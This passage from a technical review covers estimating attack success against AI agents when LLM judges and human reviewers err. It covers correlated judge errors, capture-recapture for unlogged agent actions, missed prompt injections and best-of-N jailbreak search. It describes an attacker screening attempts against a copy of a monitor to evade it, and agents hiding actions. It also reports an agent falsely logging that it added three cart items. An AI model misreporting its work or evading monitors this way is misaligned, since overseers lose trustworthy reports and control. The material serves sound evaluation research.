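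Medical statisticians have found the same weakness. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (Pepe and Janes, 2007) derives formulas for the three-test model and concludes that they "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* (van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues) reports that tests of fit have problems detecting violations large enough to matter. A disease may also have a third state that a two-class model leaves out, such as a past infection to which some tests still react. Omitting this state can badly bias the estimated prevalence and error rates without any routine test of fit detecting it.

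Even when the two-class model clearly fails, the data may not show which model should replace it. Albert and Dodd compared different ways of modelling the dependence between tests in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (2004). According to a summary from the NIH, the US medical research agency, they found that the estimates are sensitive to this choice, but that telling the competing models apart is "generally nearly impossible".

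When several tests share errors, the estimates for an independent test can be the least accurate. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 500 people, half of them infected. Each person took four similar blood tests and a bacterial culture. All five tests had a typical sensitivity of 0.65, and the culture had a specificity of 0.99. When the blood tests tended to miss the same infected people, a model that assumed the tests erred independently estimated the blood tests' specificities well. But its 95% interval for the culture's specificity contained the true value in only 8.3% of the datasets, probably because the model treated the culture's correct positives as false alarms when the four blood tests were negative.

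The same effect may occur when an evaluator adds a different kind of judge to a panel. Suppose a fourth judge joins the three in the opening example and catches 80% of all successes, including 80% of the 500 that the others can't detect. It will be the only judge to flag about 400 successes. The model still fits perfectly, and the estimated success rate is still 5%. The model gives the new judge a specificity of 0.96 because it treats those 400 correct flags as false alarms. Reading a few of the runs that only the new judge flagged would expose the error.

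### Replies from the models' defenders

Defenders of latent class models agree that conditional independence often fails, but point out that the models don't require it. A log-linear model, for example, adds a term for each pair of judges. Within a class, the logarithm of the relative frequency of a pattern is

Σ λⱼ·vⱼ + Σ λⱼₖ·vⱼ·vₖ,

where vⱼ is 1 if judge j flags the run and 0 otherwise. The second sum runs over pairs of judges, and λⱼₖ measures how strongly judges j and k agree beyond what the true outcome explains. If every λⱼₖ is zero, the model reduces to conditional independence.

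The extra terms require more judges. With a term for every pair of judges in both classes, four judges give 15 independent frequencies for 21 unknowns, five give 31 for 31, and six give 63 for 43. A unique answer requires at least as many frequencies as unknowns, but having enough doesn't guarantee one. Evaluators can use fewer judges if they know which pairs share errors, for instance because two judges use the same underlying model.

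Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, tested this approach on simulated data with patterns of dependence based on studies of HIV, tuberculosis and other diseases. When they specified which tests were dependent, the model performed much better than the independence model, though not consistently well. They also included every pair of tests with shrinkage priors, which pull each λⱼₖ towards zero unless the data strongly support a nonzero value. This worked reasonably well when the dependence was confined to one class, but with more complex dependence the fitting procedure often failed to converge. They warn that the usual misfit statistics are unreliable for identifying which tests are dependent.

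Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence between tests among infected people, even when researchers only suspect it. In their simulations, allowing for dependence when there was none reduced efficiency by at most 2%. They also say that assuming independence is still much better than treating an imperfect test as the truth. When they treated the culture as perfect, the 95% intervals for the blood tests' specificity never contained the true value. In the opening example, assuming independence is only slightly better. The latent class model gives an attack success rate of 5%, compared with 4% when one judge is treated as perfect, and the true rate is 10%.

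A dependence model can't detect a blind spot like the one in that example. The independence model already fits perfectly, so nothing in the data supports adding terms for dependence. An evaluator could put a prior on the share of successes that no judge can detect. If earlier audits suggested that this share was between 20% and 50%, a model estimate of 5% would become a range of 6.3% to 10%. This is reasonable, but the width of the range comes entirely from the earlier audits.

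Two of the critics, Albert and Dodd, gave the most convincing reply in a later paper. According to the NIH summary, they assumed that researchers know the true state in a fraction of cases, and even a small percentage of such cases made the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed dependence. In the opening example, correctly labeling a random 5% of the runs (500 runs) would reveal about 50 successes, including about 25 that no judge had flagged. The independence model predicts fewer than one unflagged success in that sample. In security testing, though, labeling a small share of runs is not always enough. If the true success rate were 0.2%, the same 500 labels would include about one success.

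### How often language models make the same mistakes

The largest study of shared errors covers many models but does not test them on attacks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, then asked how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
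|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company and architecture. Replacing weak judges with strong ones from different companies may therefore improve each judge without making their remaining errors independent.

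These percentages don't measure how often two judges would miss the same attack. Models are more likely to pick some wrong answers than others, so even models with no common origin would agree more often than if they guessed at random. When a verdict can only be "success" or "failure", two judges that are wrong about the same run always give the same wrong verdict, so the rate that matters for a panel is how often its judges are wrong about the same run.

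*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured this directly. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The main test used 1,000 items, each with labels from 100 people, and treated the most common human label as correct. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula given earlier for repeated verdicts, nine such judges are worth

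9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent ones, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could raise this above about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all the judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected from independent errors. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% by majority vote.

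Choosing judges from different companies did not remove the correlation between them. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each company lowered the number of effective votes to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94. On a different task, choosing the better of two replies, the number of effective votes was 1.99.

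Ambiguous sentences probably explain part of the correlation between judges, but not most of it. The researchers deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, and a judge that differs from the human majority on those may not be making a mistake. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. The study didn't test judgments of whether an attack had succeeded, and newer models may behave differently.

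A correlation of this size would make a panel of judges much more likely to miss a successful attack. If three judges each miss 40% of successful attacks independently, all three miss 6.4% of them. With a correlation of 0.39 between their misses, all three would miss about 19%, assuming the correlation arises because some attacks are harder to recognise than others (the beta-binomial model described earlier).

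*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) provides evidence closer to agent security. It reports figures from an earlier analysis of *AgentRewardBench*, in which three automatic judges and human experts scored the same runs of web agents. Among runs with the same true outcome and similar length, the dependence between judges was between 0.41 and 0.70, whereas a latent class model assumes it is zero. Two of the judges use the same underlying model, which probably accounts for some of this dependence. The runs were ordinary tasks rather than attacks, and Ameur and colleagues did not repeat the analysis, but it does cover agents' full records rather than short texts.

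### Reporting a range of rates

An evaluator who can't assume independence can report every true rate that is compatible with a limited amount of dependence. Ameur and colleagues start from the three covariances and the third central moment that the three-judge method uses, which together determine the rate under independence. To allow for dependence, they let each of these four observed numbers differ by up to Γ from the value predicted under independence, and keep every rate for which some set of error rates meets that condition.

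They illustrate this with simulated judges that share a source of error. The true rate is 52.5%, and the independence model estimates 50.2%. Setting Γ to match the dependence in the simulation gives a range of 41.3% to 59.7%. Halving Γ narrows the range to 45.7% to 54.7%, which still contains the true rate.

The evaluator can't estimate Γ from the verdicts of the same three judges. In the blind spot example, Γ can't be zero even though the verdicts fit independence perfectly. The covariance between any two judges there is 0.030, while judges with the true error rates and independent errors would have a covariance of 0.014. A range that includes the true rate must allow for at least that difference. Ameur and colleagues therefore require Γ to come from outside, such as from human labels or a range fixed in advance. Without such a source, they advise reporting how the estimate changes as Γ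 grows, and not using it to declare one agent better than another.

Ameur and colleagues also compared the three judges with a random audit, in which people label 10% of the runs. As the simulated dependence increased, the average error of the estimate from the judges alone rose from 0.85 to 3.4 percentage points. With the audit, the error stayed between 0.6 and 1.0 points. An error of 3.4 points is modest when about half of all runs succeed, but it could be larger than the attack success rate of a well-defended agent. They recommend the audit as the default when an evaluator can pay for human labels, with the judges as an additional check.

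### Estimating unseen attacks from overlap

Capture–recapture is another way to estimate how many attacks all the judges missed. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have marks.

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 successful attacks in a set of runs, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 40. If the second reviewer was equally likely to find any success, those 30 finds should also be half of the total, which is therefore 60. In symbols,

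N = n₁·n₂/m = 40 × 30/20 = 60,

where m is the number on both lists. The reviewers found 50 different attacks between them, so an estimated 10 remain unseen.

This is a latent class model with two judges that never raise false alarms. Verdicts from two judges usually give too few frequencies to determine the true rate, but fixing both specificities at 1 leaves three unknowns for three frequencies. False alarms would make the estimate too high, because two judges rarely raise the same one by chance, so the overlap between their lists would look too small.

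The estimate is too low if both reviewers are unable to recognise the same successful attacks. If the runs contain another 40 of these, the two lists and their overlap stay the same, so the formula still gives 60 when the true number is 100.

The estimate is also too low if some attacks are merely harder to find. Suppose there are 100 successes, and each reviewer independently finds 80% of the 50 easy ones and 20% of the 50 hard ones. Each list contains 50 attacks, with 34 on both, so the estimate is 50 × 50/34, or about 74. The reviewers have already found 66 between them, so the method accounts for only about 8 of the 34 they missed. The estimate can also be too high if reviewers specialise. For example, if one looks mainly for leaked data and the other for sabotaged code, their lists will overlap little.

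### Six conditions for counting unlogged actions

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture–recapture to estimate how many of agents' actions were missing from every log. The main study replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system while repeatedly shutting down and restarting the components that forward the logs. Each run contained 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them appeared in no log. A separate ledger, hidden from the estimator, held the true count.

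Each run had three records: a log from the sender of each action, a log from the receiver, and the final state of the environment, including outgoing messages. Theodoro combined the two logs into one list and used the final state as the second. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs failed checks on timing and completeness, in many cases apparently because the laptop running the tests went to sleep or ran low on battery. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300, which is too few to show that the method met its 90% target.

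With only the two logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average. The same outages had removed records from both logs, so the overlap between them was little help in estimating what both had lost. The final state omitted actions that the agent later undid or overwrote, but it was useful because outages did not affect it.

Theodoro lists six conditions for trusting such an estimate:

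1. No reliable counter already numbers every action. If one exists, the evaluator should read it instead.
2. Each action's records can be matched exactly across the logs.
3. At least two logs record every route that an action can take, item by item, and no log loses a whole batch at once.
4. One of the records is of a different kind from the others.
5. Actions that the logs lose together are as visible in that record as all other actions.
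6. The interval allows for losses that come in blocks.

In simulations, the method could fail badly when one of its conditions didn't hold. When actions that were invisible in the final state went missing from the logs 20% more often than other actions, the intervals contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, yet they were barely wider than before. They contained it 75.9% of the time when the agent could run many actions through a script that the logs recorded as a single call, and 55.9% of the time when the logs lost blocks of 12 consecutive actions. The estimates showed no sign of these failures, so Theodoro advises checking the conditions by reviewing how the system is built.

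The fourth and fifth conditions also apply to a panel of judges. Three language models that read the same log can miss the same attacks, just as two logs can fail in the same outage, while a program that inspects the final state is a different kind of record. But the fifth condition is hard to meet when an agent tries to hide its actions, because it would prefer actions that neither the models nor the program can detect. No adversary deleted or altered records in Theodoro's main study. Theodoro also notes that an earlier attempt to count labelling errors with a panel of language models gave intervals that were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

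### Data that would settle the question

The most useful data would be several judges' verdicts on the same runs, with the true outcomes established another way. The evaluator would take the runs that truly succeeded, count how many every judge missed, and compare that with the number expected if the misses were independent. This doesn't require many successes. With 100 of them and three judges that each miss 40%, all three would miss about 6 if their misses were independent and about 19 if their misses had a correlation of 0.39.

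Attacks whose success a program can verify would be a good source of such runs. The evaluator could hide the program's result from the judges, then publish how many successful and how many failed attacks received each combination of verdicts. Reporting only each judge's sensitivity would not show how often judges miss the same attacks. Planted errors, like those in Ghafouri's study of health record agents, can also be used.

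These results would apply only to the kinds of attack that a program can check or a researcher thinks of planting, and the judges may all miss other kinds. A random audit of the runs that no judge flagged can find those too, provided that the reviewers can recognise them. In the opening example, an audit of 500 such runs would find about 27 successful attacks, while the latent class model predicts less than one. The audit must be much larger for a well-defended agent. If only 20 of 10,000 attacks succeed and every judge misses 10 of them, reviewers would have to read about 2,600 unflagged runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

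## Do a judge's error rates hold for new attacks and agents?

The Rogan–Gladen correction takes little work if an evaluator can measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them for the next model and the next kind of attack. But if the judge errs more often on the new runs, the correction gives a wrong rate, and nothing in the judge's verdicts shows that it is wrong.

### Spectrum bias

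A medical test's accuracy depends on which patients take it, a problem researchers call spectrum bias. Advanced disease is usually easier to detect than early disease, so a test may have higher sensitivity in a specialist clinic than in a screening programme. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* adds that specificity varies too, because patients without the disease may have other conditions that affect the test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured silicone breast implants, in which the measured accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients who had symptoms.

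*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare. AI evaluators face the same situation when they collect successful attacks from weak models and then test a strong one. The few attacks that still work may be subtler than those in the labelled set.

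A judge's sensitivity can change with the mix of cases even when the judge is completely consistent. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares judges on ag
runs with known faults. A rule-based checker caught every fault in which the agent made up an argument for a tool, and none in which it chose the wrong tool. Its sensitivity would be 90% if nine in ten faults were made-up arguments and the rest were wrong tools, but 10% if those proportions were reversed. A language model that was given only the outcome caught 34% of each type, so its sensitivity would be the same for any mix of the two.

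### The bias from reused error rates

Ameur and colleagues work out how far a reused correction misses the true rate. Let Se₀ and Sp₀ be the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the labelled runs, and Se and Sp the values on the new agent's runs. With enough data, the Rogan–Gladen estimate differs from the true rate α by

bias = [ α(Se − Se₀) + (1 − α)(Sp₀ − Sp) ] / (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1).

The first term is the change in sensitivity, weighted by the share of attacks that succeed. The second is the increase in false alarms, weighted by the share that fail. Dividing by J, as measured on the labelled runs, enlarges both terms. The estimate is correct only if neither error rate has changed or the two terms cancel.

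Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 on the labelled runs and 0.45 on a new agent's, and a specificity of 0.95 on both. If 30% of attacks on the new agent succeed, the judge reports

p = 0.45 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 17%.

The evaluator corrects the observed 17% with the old error rates and gets (0.17 − 0.05)/0.80 = 15%, which is half the true rate and slightly further from it than the uncorrected figure. Labelling more of the old runs would only narrow the interval around 15%.

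This can happen even if the judge treats every agent alike. Suppose it catches 90% of successful attacks in short runs and 30% in long ones. If eleven in twelve of the labelled successes come from short runs, its sensitivity on them is 0.85. If only three in twelve of the new agent's successes come from short runs, its sensitivity is 0.45. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts doesn't necessarily help, because it lowers the detection rate for attacks the judge usually misses. With a majority of three independent verdicts, the judge would catch 97% of the successes in short runs but only 22% of those in long runs, and the corrected rate would fall to 13%.

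At low true rates, a small change in specificity again does more damage than a large change in sensitivity.

### A simulated comparison of four agents

Ameur and colleagues tested the reused correction on a benchmark of four agents, using semi-synthetic data, which means that part of the data was simulated. They gave the correction the exact error rates for the calibration runs, so that sampling error in those rates could not explain a failure. They compared it with two random audits that use the AIPW estimator. One audit gave every run the same chance of review, and the other gave a higher chance to runs whose outcome was harder to predict. These are the results over 250 simulations:

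| Method | Average error | Largest bias for any agent | 95% intervals that contained the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused error rates | 16.8 points | 24.5 points | 1.6% |
| Audit with equal chances | 2.3 points | below 0.3 points | 93.9% |
| Audit favouring uncertain runs | 2.1 points | below 0.3 points | 95.0% |

With the reused error rates, none of the 250 simulations ranked the four agents correctly. Reusing error rates reverses the order of two agents whenever their biases differ by more than their true rates do, and in the opposite direction.

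The simulation shows how badly reusing a judge's error rates can fail, but it doesn't show how often reuse fails this badly in practice, because that depends on how much real agents and judges vary. Ameur and colleagues say tests with real agents and live judges are still needed.

### Longer runs and stronger agents

*AgentRewardBench* provides some evidence from real agents. Six researchers who work on web agents reviewed 1,302 runs by four models, using the screenshots and the agent's actions and reasoning. They recorded whether the agent achieved the user's goal, caused side effects or got stuck repeating itself. On the subset of runs that two people labelled, they agreed 89.3% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded.

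The earlier analysis of these runs that Ameur and colleagues cite also compared the sensitivity of three judges on short and long runs:

| Judge | Shortest third of runs | Longest third, including runs cut off at a limit |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 0.48 |

Correcting one agent's success rate with error rates measured on the other agents gave results between 9.7 points too high and 18.6 points too low. An evaluator who measured these judges on short runs would greatly overestimate how many successes they catch in long ones. Length may not cause this difference, because long runs probably also involve harder tasks. The successes were completed user tasks rather than attacks.

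Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, used newer judges to test whether error rates measured on one version of a coding agent can be reused for later versions. Thirty-five versions of one agent, each using a different model or configuration, had tried to fix 250 software problems, and the projects' own tests showed which fixes worked. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol read each problem and proposed fix, without running the code, and judged whether the fix solved the problem. For 20 pairs of an older and a newer version, Li used a judge's error rates on the older version to correct its verdicts on the newer one.

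The correction made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 combinations of judge and version pair, and raised the average error in the measured change from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of this increase was amplified noise, because the judges were weak at this task, with median J values between 0.19 and 0.38. But in simulations where the judge's errors did not depend on the agent, the correction multiplied the average error by only 1.5 to 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. Changes in the judges' error rates therefore account for much of the increase. On *AgentRewardBench*, the same procedure raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

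Stronger agents also fooled the judges more often. Among failed fixes to the same problem, the judges accepted those from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the other half. Li found the same pattern in eight versions of a different coding agent, on the same 250 problems. The flaws in these fixes were ordinary mistakes, but in a sabotage test, accepting a flawed fix would be a miss. A judge measured on an older agent could therefore miss more of a newer agent's sabotage than its recorded sensitivity suggests.

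A harmless difference in how agents behave can also change a judge's error rates. Li had four judges score customer service conversations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On retail tasks, GPT-4o's true success rate was 9 points lower than Claude's, but one judge, GPT-6 Sol, scored it 17.8 points higher than Claude's. The written policy told agents not to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often, but the benchmark doesn't count breaking it as a failure. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in about a third of the cases where it rejected a successful conversation by Claude, and never when it rejected a successful one by GPT-4o.

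### New kinds of prompt injection

The clearest evidence about attacks concerns injection detectors, which look for an injection in a text rather than for signs that it worked. *Confidently Wrong*, published in June 2026, set each of three detectors to flag 1% of harmless direct prompts, then kept that threshold for other kinds of input:

| | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, larger | Prompt-Guard-2, smaller |
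|---|---|---|---|
| Missed direct injections | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Missed jailbreak prompts | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Missed scams or misinformation hidden in documents | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Missed changes of task hidden in documents | 69% | 69% | 97% |
| False alarms on ordinary documents | 40% | 15% | 3% |

The larger Prompt-Guard-2 detector's error rates on jailbreaks would not hold for injections that secretly change the model's task, for example by telling it to translate its answer or write it in code. The detector catches 99% of jailbreaks but only 31% of these injections. Its false alarm rate also rises from 1% to 15% on ordinary documents.

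One cause is the text around the injection. ProtectAI-v2 gave the same harmless-sounding instructions an average attack score of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside a document. Meaningless padding as long as the document did not lower the score, so length wasn't responsible for the drop.

Attacks that a detector misses can succeed about as often as those it catches. *Confidently Wrong* tested this by running 210 hidden injections against two small open-weight Qwen models with no other defence. For the two larger detectors, 38% to 44% of the missed injections succeeded, compared with 37% to 46% of the caught ones. The smallest detector caught only 11 injections, too few for a useful comparison.

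An evaluator therefore can't assume misses are harmless without checking them. With ProtectAI-v2 in front of the larger Qwen model, 26% of all injections both escaped detection and worked. Counting every miss as a failed attack would have given a success rate of zero. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference between the success rates of missed and caught injections. For this detector and model, the 95% intervals were 31% to 46% for missed injections and 34% to 58% for caught ones. More capable target models might also behave differently.

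### How repeated attempts select the judge's errors

Error rates can also change when an attacker searches through many attempts. An attacker who keeps every output the judge flags will also keep its false alarms. If the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each failed attempt, independently of the others, then 100 failed attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking a judge on the whole search procedure, because a judge that does well on single replies can do badly on the replies a search selects.

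Some search methods also produce unusually misleading replies. *JailMeter* (2026), which re-evaluates 11 jailbreak methods, finds that those that repeatedly reword a harmful request often change its meaning. The model then answers a different question, and a judge that checks only whether the model refused counts the reply as a success. The false alarm rate on such replies may be far above the 1% that the evaluator measured on ordinary ones.

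Forecasts of attack success inherit the same errors. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the share of harmful requests for which the judge will flag at least one of N attempts. They allow some requests to be easier to jailbreak than others and derive a curve of the form

1 − C·N^(−a),

where a larger value of a makes the rate rise faster. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points. But the curve predicts the judge's flags, not true successes. A judge with an independent 1% false alarm rate would flag almost every request by 1,000 attempts even if no attack ever worked.

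False alarms don't fully explain why repeated attempts succeed more often, however. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the chance that at least one flagged reply to each request was truly harmful. This correction lowered success rates considerably in some settings, but repeated sampling remained much more effective than a single try because most requests had produced several harmful replies. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, by contrast, correction moved one repeated-sampling attack from first place to last.

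An attacker who wants to go unnoticed selects attempts that the monitor misses. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed and the monitor catches 90% of the successes. Only 1% of attempts then succeed undetected, but in 100 independent tries the attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one. If the attacker can test attempts against a copy of the monitor and uses only those the copy doesn't flag, the monitor will catch none of them, as long as it gives the same verdicts as the copy. The sensitivity of 0.90 was correct for random attempts, but it doesn't measure how often the monitor catches the attempts this attacker chooses.

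### When an evaluator can reuse error rates

Reusing a judge's error rates works well when the new runs resemble the labelled ones and only the share of successes has changed. When *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this case, the average bias of the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed below 0.7 points, while a method that calibrates the judge's continuous scores was off by up to 14 points. Rerunning the same attacks on a slightly modified model may come close to this case, although small changes to a model can also change how it writes.

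A judge's errors can make an estimated rate wrong without changing how agents rank. In *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual agents, the agents ranked in the same order under three judges and a human reference. But language models judged only two of the benchmark's seven checks, and the matching rankings don't show that any agent's success rate was right.

If the runs differ in ways that the evaluator can record, it may be possible to correct for the difference. Suppose half of the new agent's runs in the earlier example are short and half are long. The evaluator can correct each group with its own sensitivity and then average the results:

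| Runs | Sensitivity | Reported rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.90 | 17.75% | 15% |
| Long | 0.30 | 16.25% | 45% |
| All | 0.45 | 17% | 30% |

This recovers the true rate of 30%. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a related idea, estimating how a judge's bias depends on features of a response and applying that estimate to new models. Such methods work only if the recorded features capture whatever changes the judge's accuracy. Separating runs by length would not help if the judge were less accurate because the style of attack was new.

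Recording more features also takes many more labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 kinds of run, which differed in length, type of task and number of tool calls. They required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures of each kind. With 600 labels, they could cover only 21% of the new runs on average. With 4,800 labels, they could cover 80%, and the average error fell from 18.8 points to 7.7. Labelling a random 12% of the new runs instead gave an average error of about 2 points. The requirement is even harder to meet in security testing, because successes can be rare. Five successes of each kind adds up to 240, and at a success rate of 5%, finding that many takes labelling about 4,800 randomly chosen runs, even if the successes are spread perfectly evenly across the kinds.

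### Bounds for runs outside the labelled set

If the labelled set contains no runs of a certain kind, the evaluator can report a range instead of guessing the judge's error rates. Ameur and colleagues let ν be the successes among the covered runs, as a share of all runs, and ρ the share of runs that are not covered. The uncovered runs could all have failed or all have succeeded, so

ν ≤ α ≤ ν + ρ.

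In their example, ν is 44.5% and ρ is 20%, so the true rate must be between 44.5% and 64.5%. It is 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short runs to all the runs gives 43.1%, which is below that range.

The range is valid but often too wide to be useful. If successes among covered runs make up 1% of all runs and another 20% of runs are uncovered, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 21%. Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If the evaluator has good reason to believe that attacks succeeded in at most a tenth of the uncovered runs, the upper limit falls to 3%.

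### Recalibration

Evaluators can also periodically remeasure the judge's error rates. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls drift in the judge or the human raters the main way calibration fails in production, and suggests monitoring one of the calibration model's parameters for a sudden collapse. Many teams instead rerun the judge on a fixed set of old labelled outputs. Li points out that this detects changes in the judge but not new errors caused by a new agent's outputs. Recalibration has to include fresh labels for the new agent's outputs.

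A few successful attacks are enough to reveal a large change in the judge's sensitivity. In the earlier example, the judge should catch about 17 of 20 successful attacks if its sensitivity is still 0.85, but only about 9 if it has fallen to 0.45. Finding 20 successes requires labeling about 67 randomly chosen attempts if the true success rate is 30%, but about 2,000 if it is 1%. An evaluator who has collected that many labels from the new agent can estimate its attack success rate directly from them, without the old error rates.

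### Audits that can stop at any time

Evaluators may want to label new runs gradually and stop as soon as the answer is clear. This is risky with ordinary 95% intervals, because each time they check the interval is another chance for it to miss the true rate. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recalculated the interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs. Every interval contained the true rate in only 53.5% of the audits.

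Their alternative treats each possible success rate θ as a claim to bet against. After each run, the evaluator calculates

W = m − θ + (R/π)(Y − m).

As in the AIPW estimator, m is the prediction, π is the chance of review and Y is the human label. R is 1 if the run gets a label and 0 otherwise. If θ is the true rate, W averages zero.

An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and divides it between bets that W tends to be positive and bets that it tends to be negative. After each run, the money in each bet of the first kind is multiplied by 1 + λW, and the money in each bet of the second kind by 1 − λW, where λ is a small stake. If θ is correct, these bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The evaluator rules out every θ for which the gambler reaches 20 units. The remaining values form an interval that stays valid however often the evaluator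 checks it and whenever they decide to stop.

In 99.5% of the simulated audits, these intervals contained the true rate from start to finish, but at the end they were wider on average than ordinary intervals. The evaluator can also use earlier labels to decide which kinds of run to review more often, as long as every run keeps a known minimum chance of review.

The method assumes that the true rate stays constant during the audit. This is reasonable when a fixed agent faces attacks drawn independently from a fixed set, but not when the attacker learns from earlier attempts. A developer who updates the agent halfway through has to start a new audit.

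## How far can human reviewers be taken as the truth?

Audits, recalibration and the Rogan–Gladen correction usually rely on human labels, and most of the calculations so far have treated those labels as correct. But reviewers can overlook a successful attack that is visible in the record. They can also read the record correctly and still disagree about whether the attack succeeded. More careful reading reduces oversights, but it can't settle disagreements about what counts as success.

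### What overlooked successes do to the estimate

The Rogan–Gladen formula works for reviewers as well as for judges. If reviewers recognise a share r of the successful attacks they read, wrongly label a share f of the failed ones as successes, and find successes in a share q of the runs, the true share is

m = (q − f)/(r − f).

If reviewers recognize 80% of successful attacks (r = 0.8) and never mistake a failure for a success (f = 0), an audit that finds successes in 1% of runs implies a true share of 1.25%. The same correction would raise the estimated rate in the earlier audit of 10,000 runs from 2.48% to 3.1%. As with a judge, a few false alarms can more than cancel out this increase. If the same reviewers also mislabel 0.5% of failures as successes, the true share in the first example is only 0.63%, and if they mislabel 1% of failures, there may be no successes. False alarms are easier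 to fix than missed successes because reviewers only have to re-read the few runs they called successes.

When reviewers miss successful attacks, they also make a good judge look worse than it is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and a judge labels every run correctly. Reviewers who catch 80% of successes find 160 of them, so they record the judge's other 40 flags as false alarms. The judge's sensitivity still appears to be 1, but its specificity appears to be 800/840, or 0.952. Using these figures to correct the judge's accurate 20% gives 16%, the same underestimate the reviewers made. If a new agent had a true rate of 2%, the judge would again be exactly right, but the correction would change its estimate to −2.9%.

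This example assumes that reviewers miss successful attacks at random. If they tend to miss the same subtle attacks as the judge, the judge looks better than it is. Suppose the judge catches 60% of successful attacks, and reviewers recognise 95% of the ones it caught but only half of the ones it missed. The judge would then appear to catch 74% when measured against the reviewers' labels.

### How much people overlook

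AI medical scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In a test of one scribe, clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of its notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. These figures come from a preprint that Bergman and colleagues posted on medRxiv on 21 August 2026, which compares the scribe's notes with clinicians' own for 385 consultations. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026), a census of errors in notes by three such products, cites the preprint. Bergman and colleagues were all affiliated with the vendor of the scribe they tested, so they had an interest in a low error rate.

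The two percentages don't show whether the clinicians or the automated reviewer was right. If the automated reviewer was right, the clinicians caught at most about a quarter of the faulty notes. If the clinicians were right, the automated reviewer wrongly flagged at least 19% of the sound ones. The truth may well lie in between, since the two may also have applied different standards.

People also overlook errors when they supervise agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of 12 people each with an agent that operates a web browser. In one study, participants ran several tasks at once and could inspect the agent's steps and screenshots. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers and 10 of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices.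 In the failed pizza order, the agent logged that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two.

These counts measure the person and the agent together, so they don't give a value for r. One participant, for instance, noticed an error and considered it acceptable. A paid reviewer who reads one run at a time and looks for a specific attack should also do better than someone supervising several tasks.

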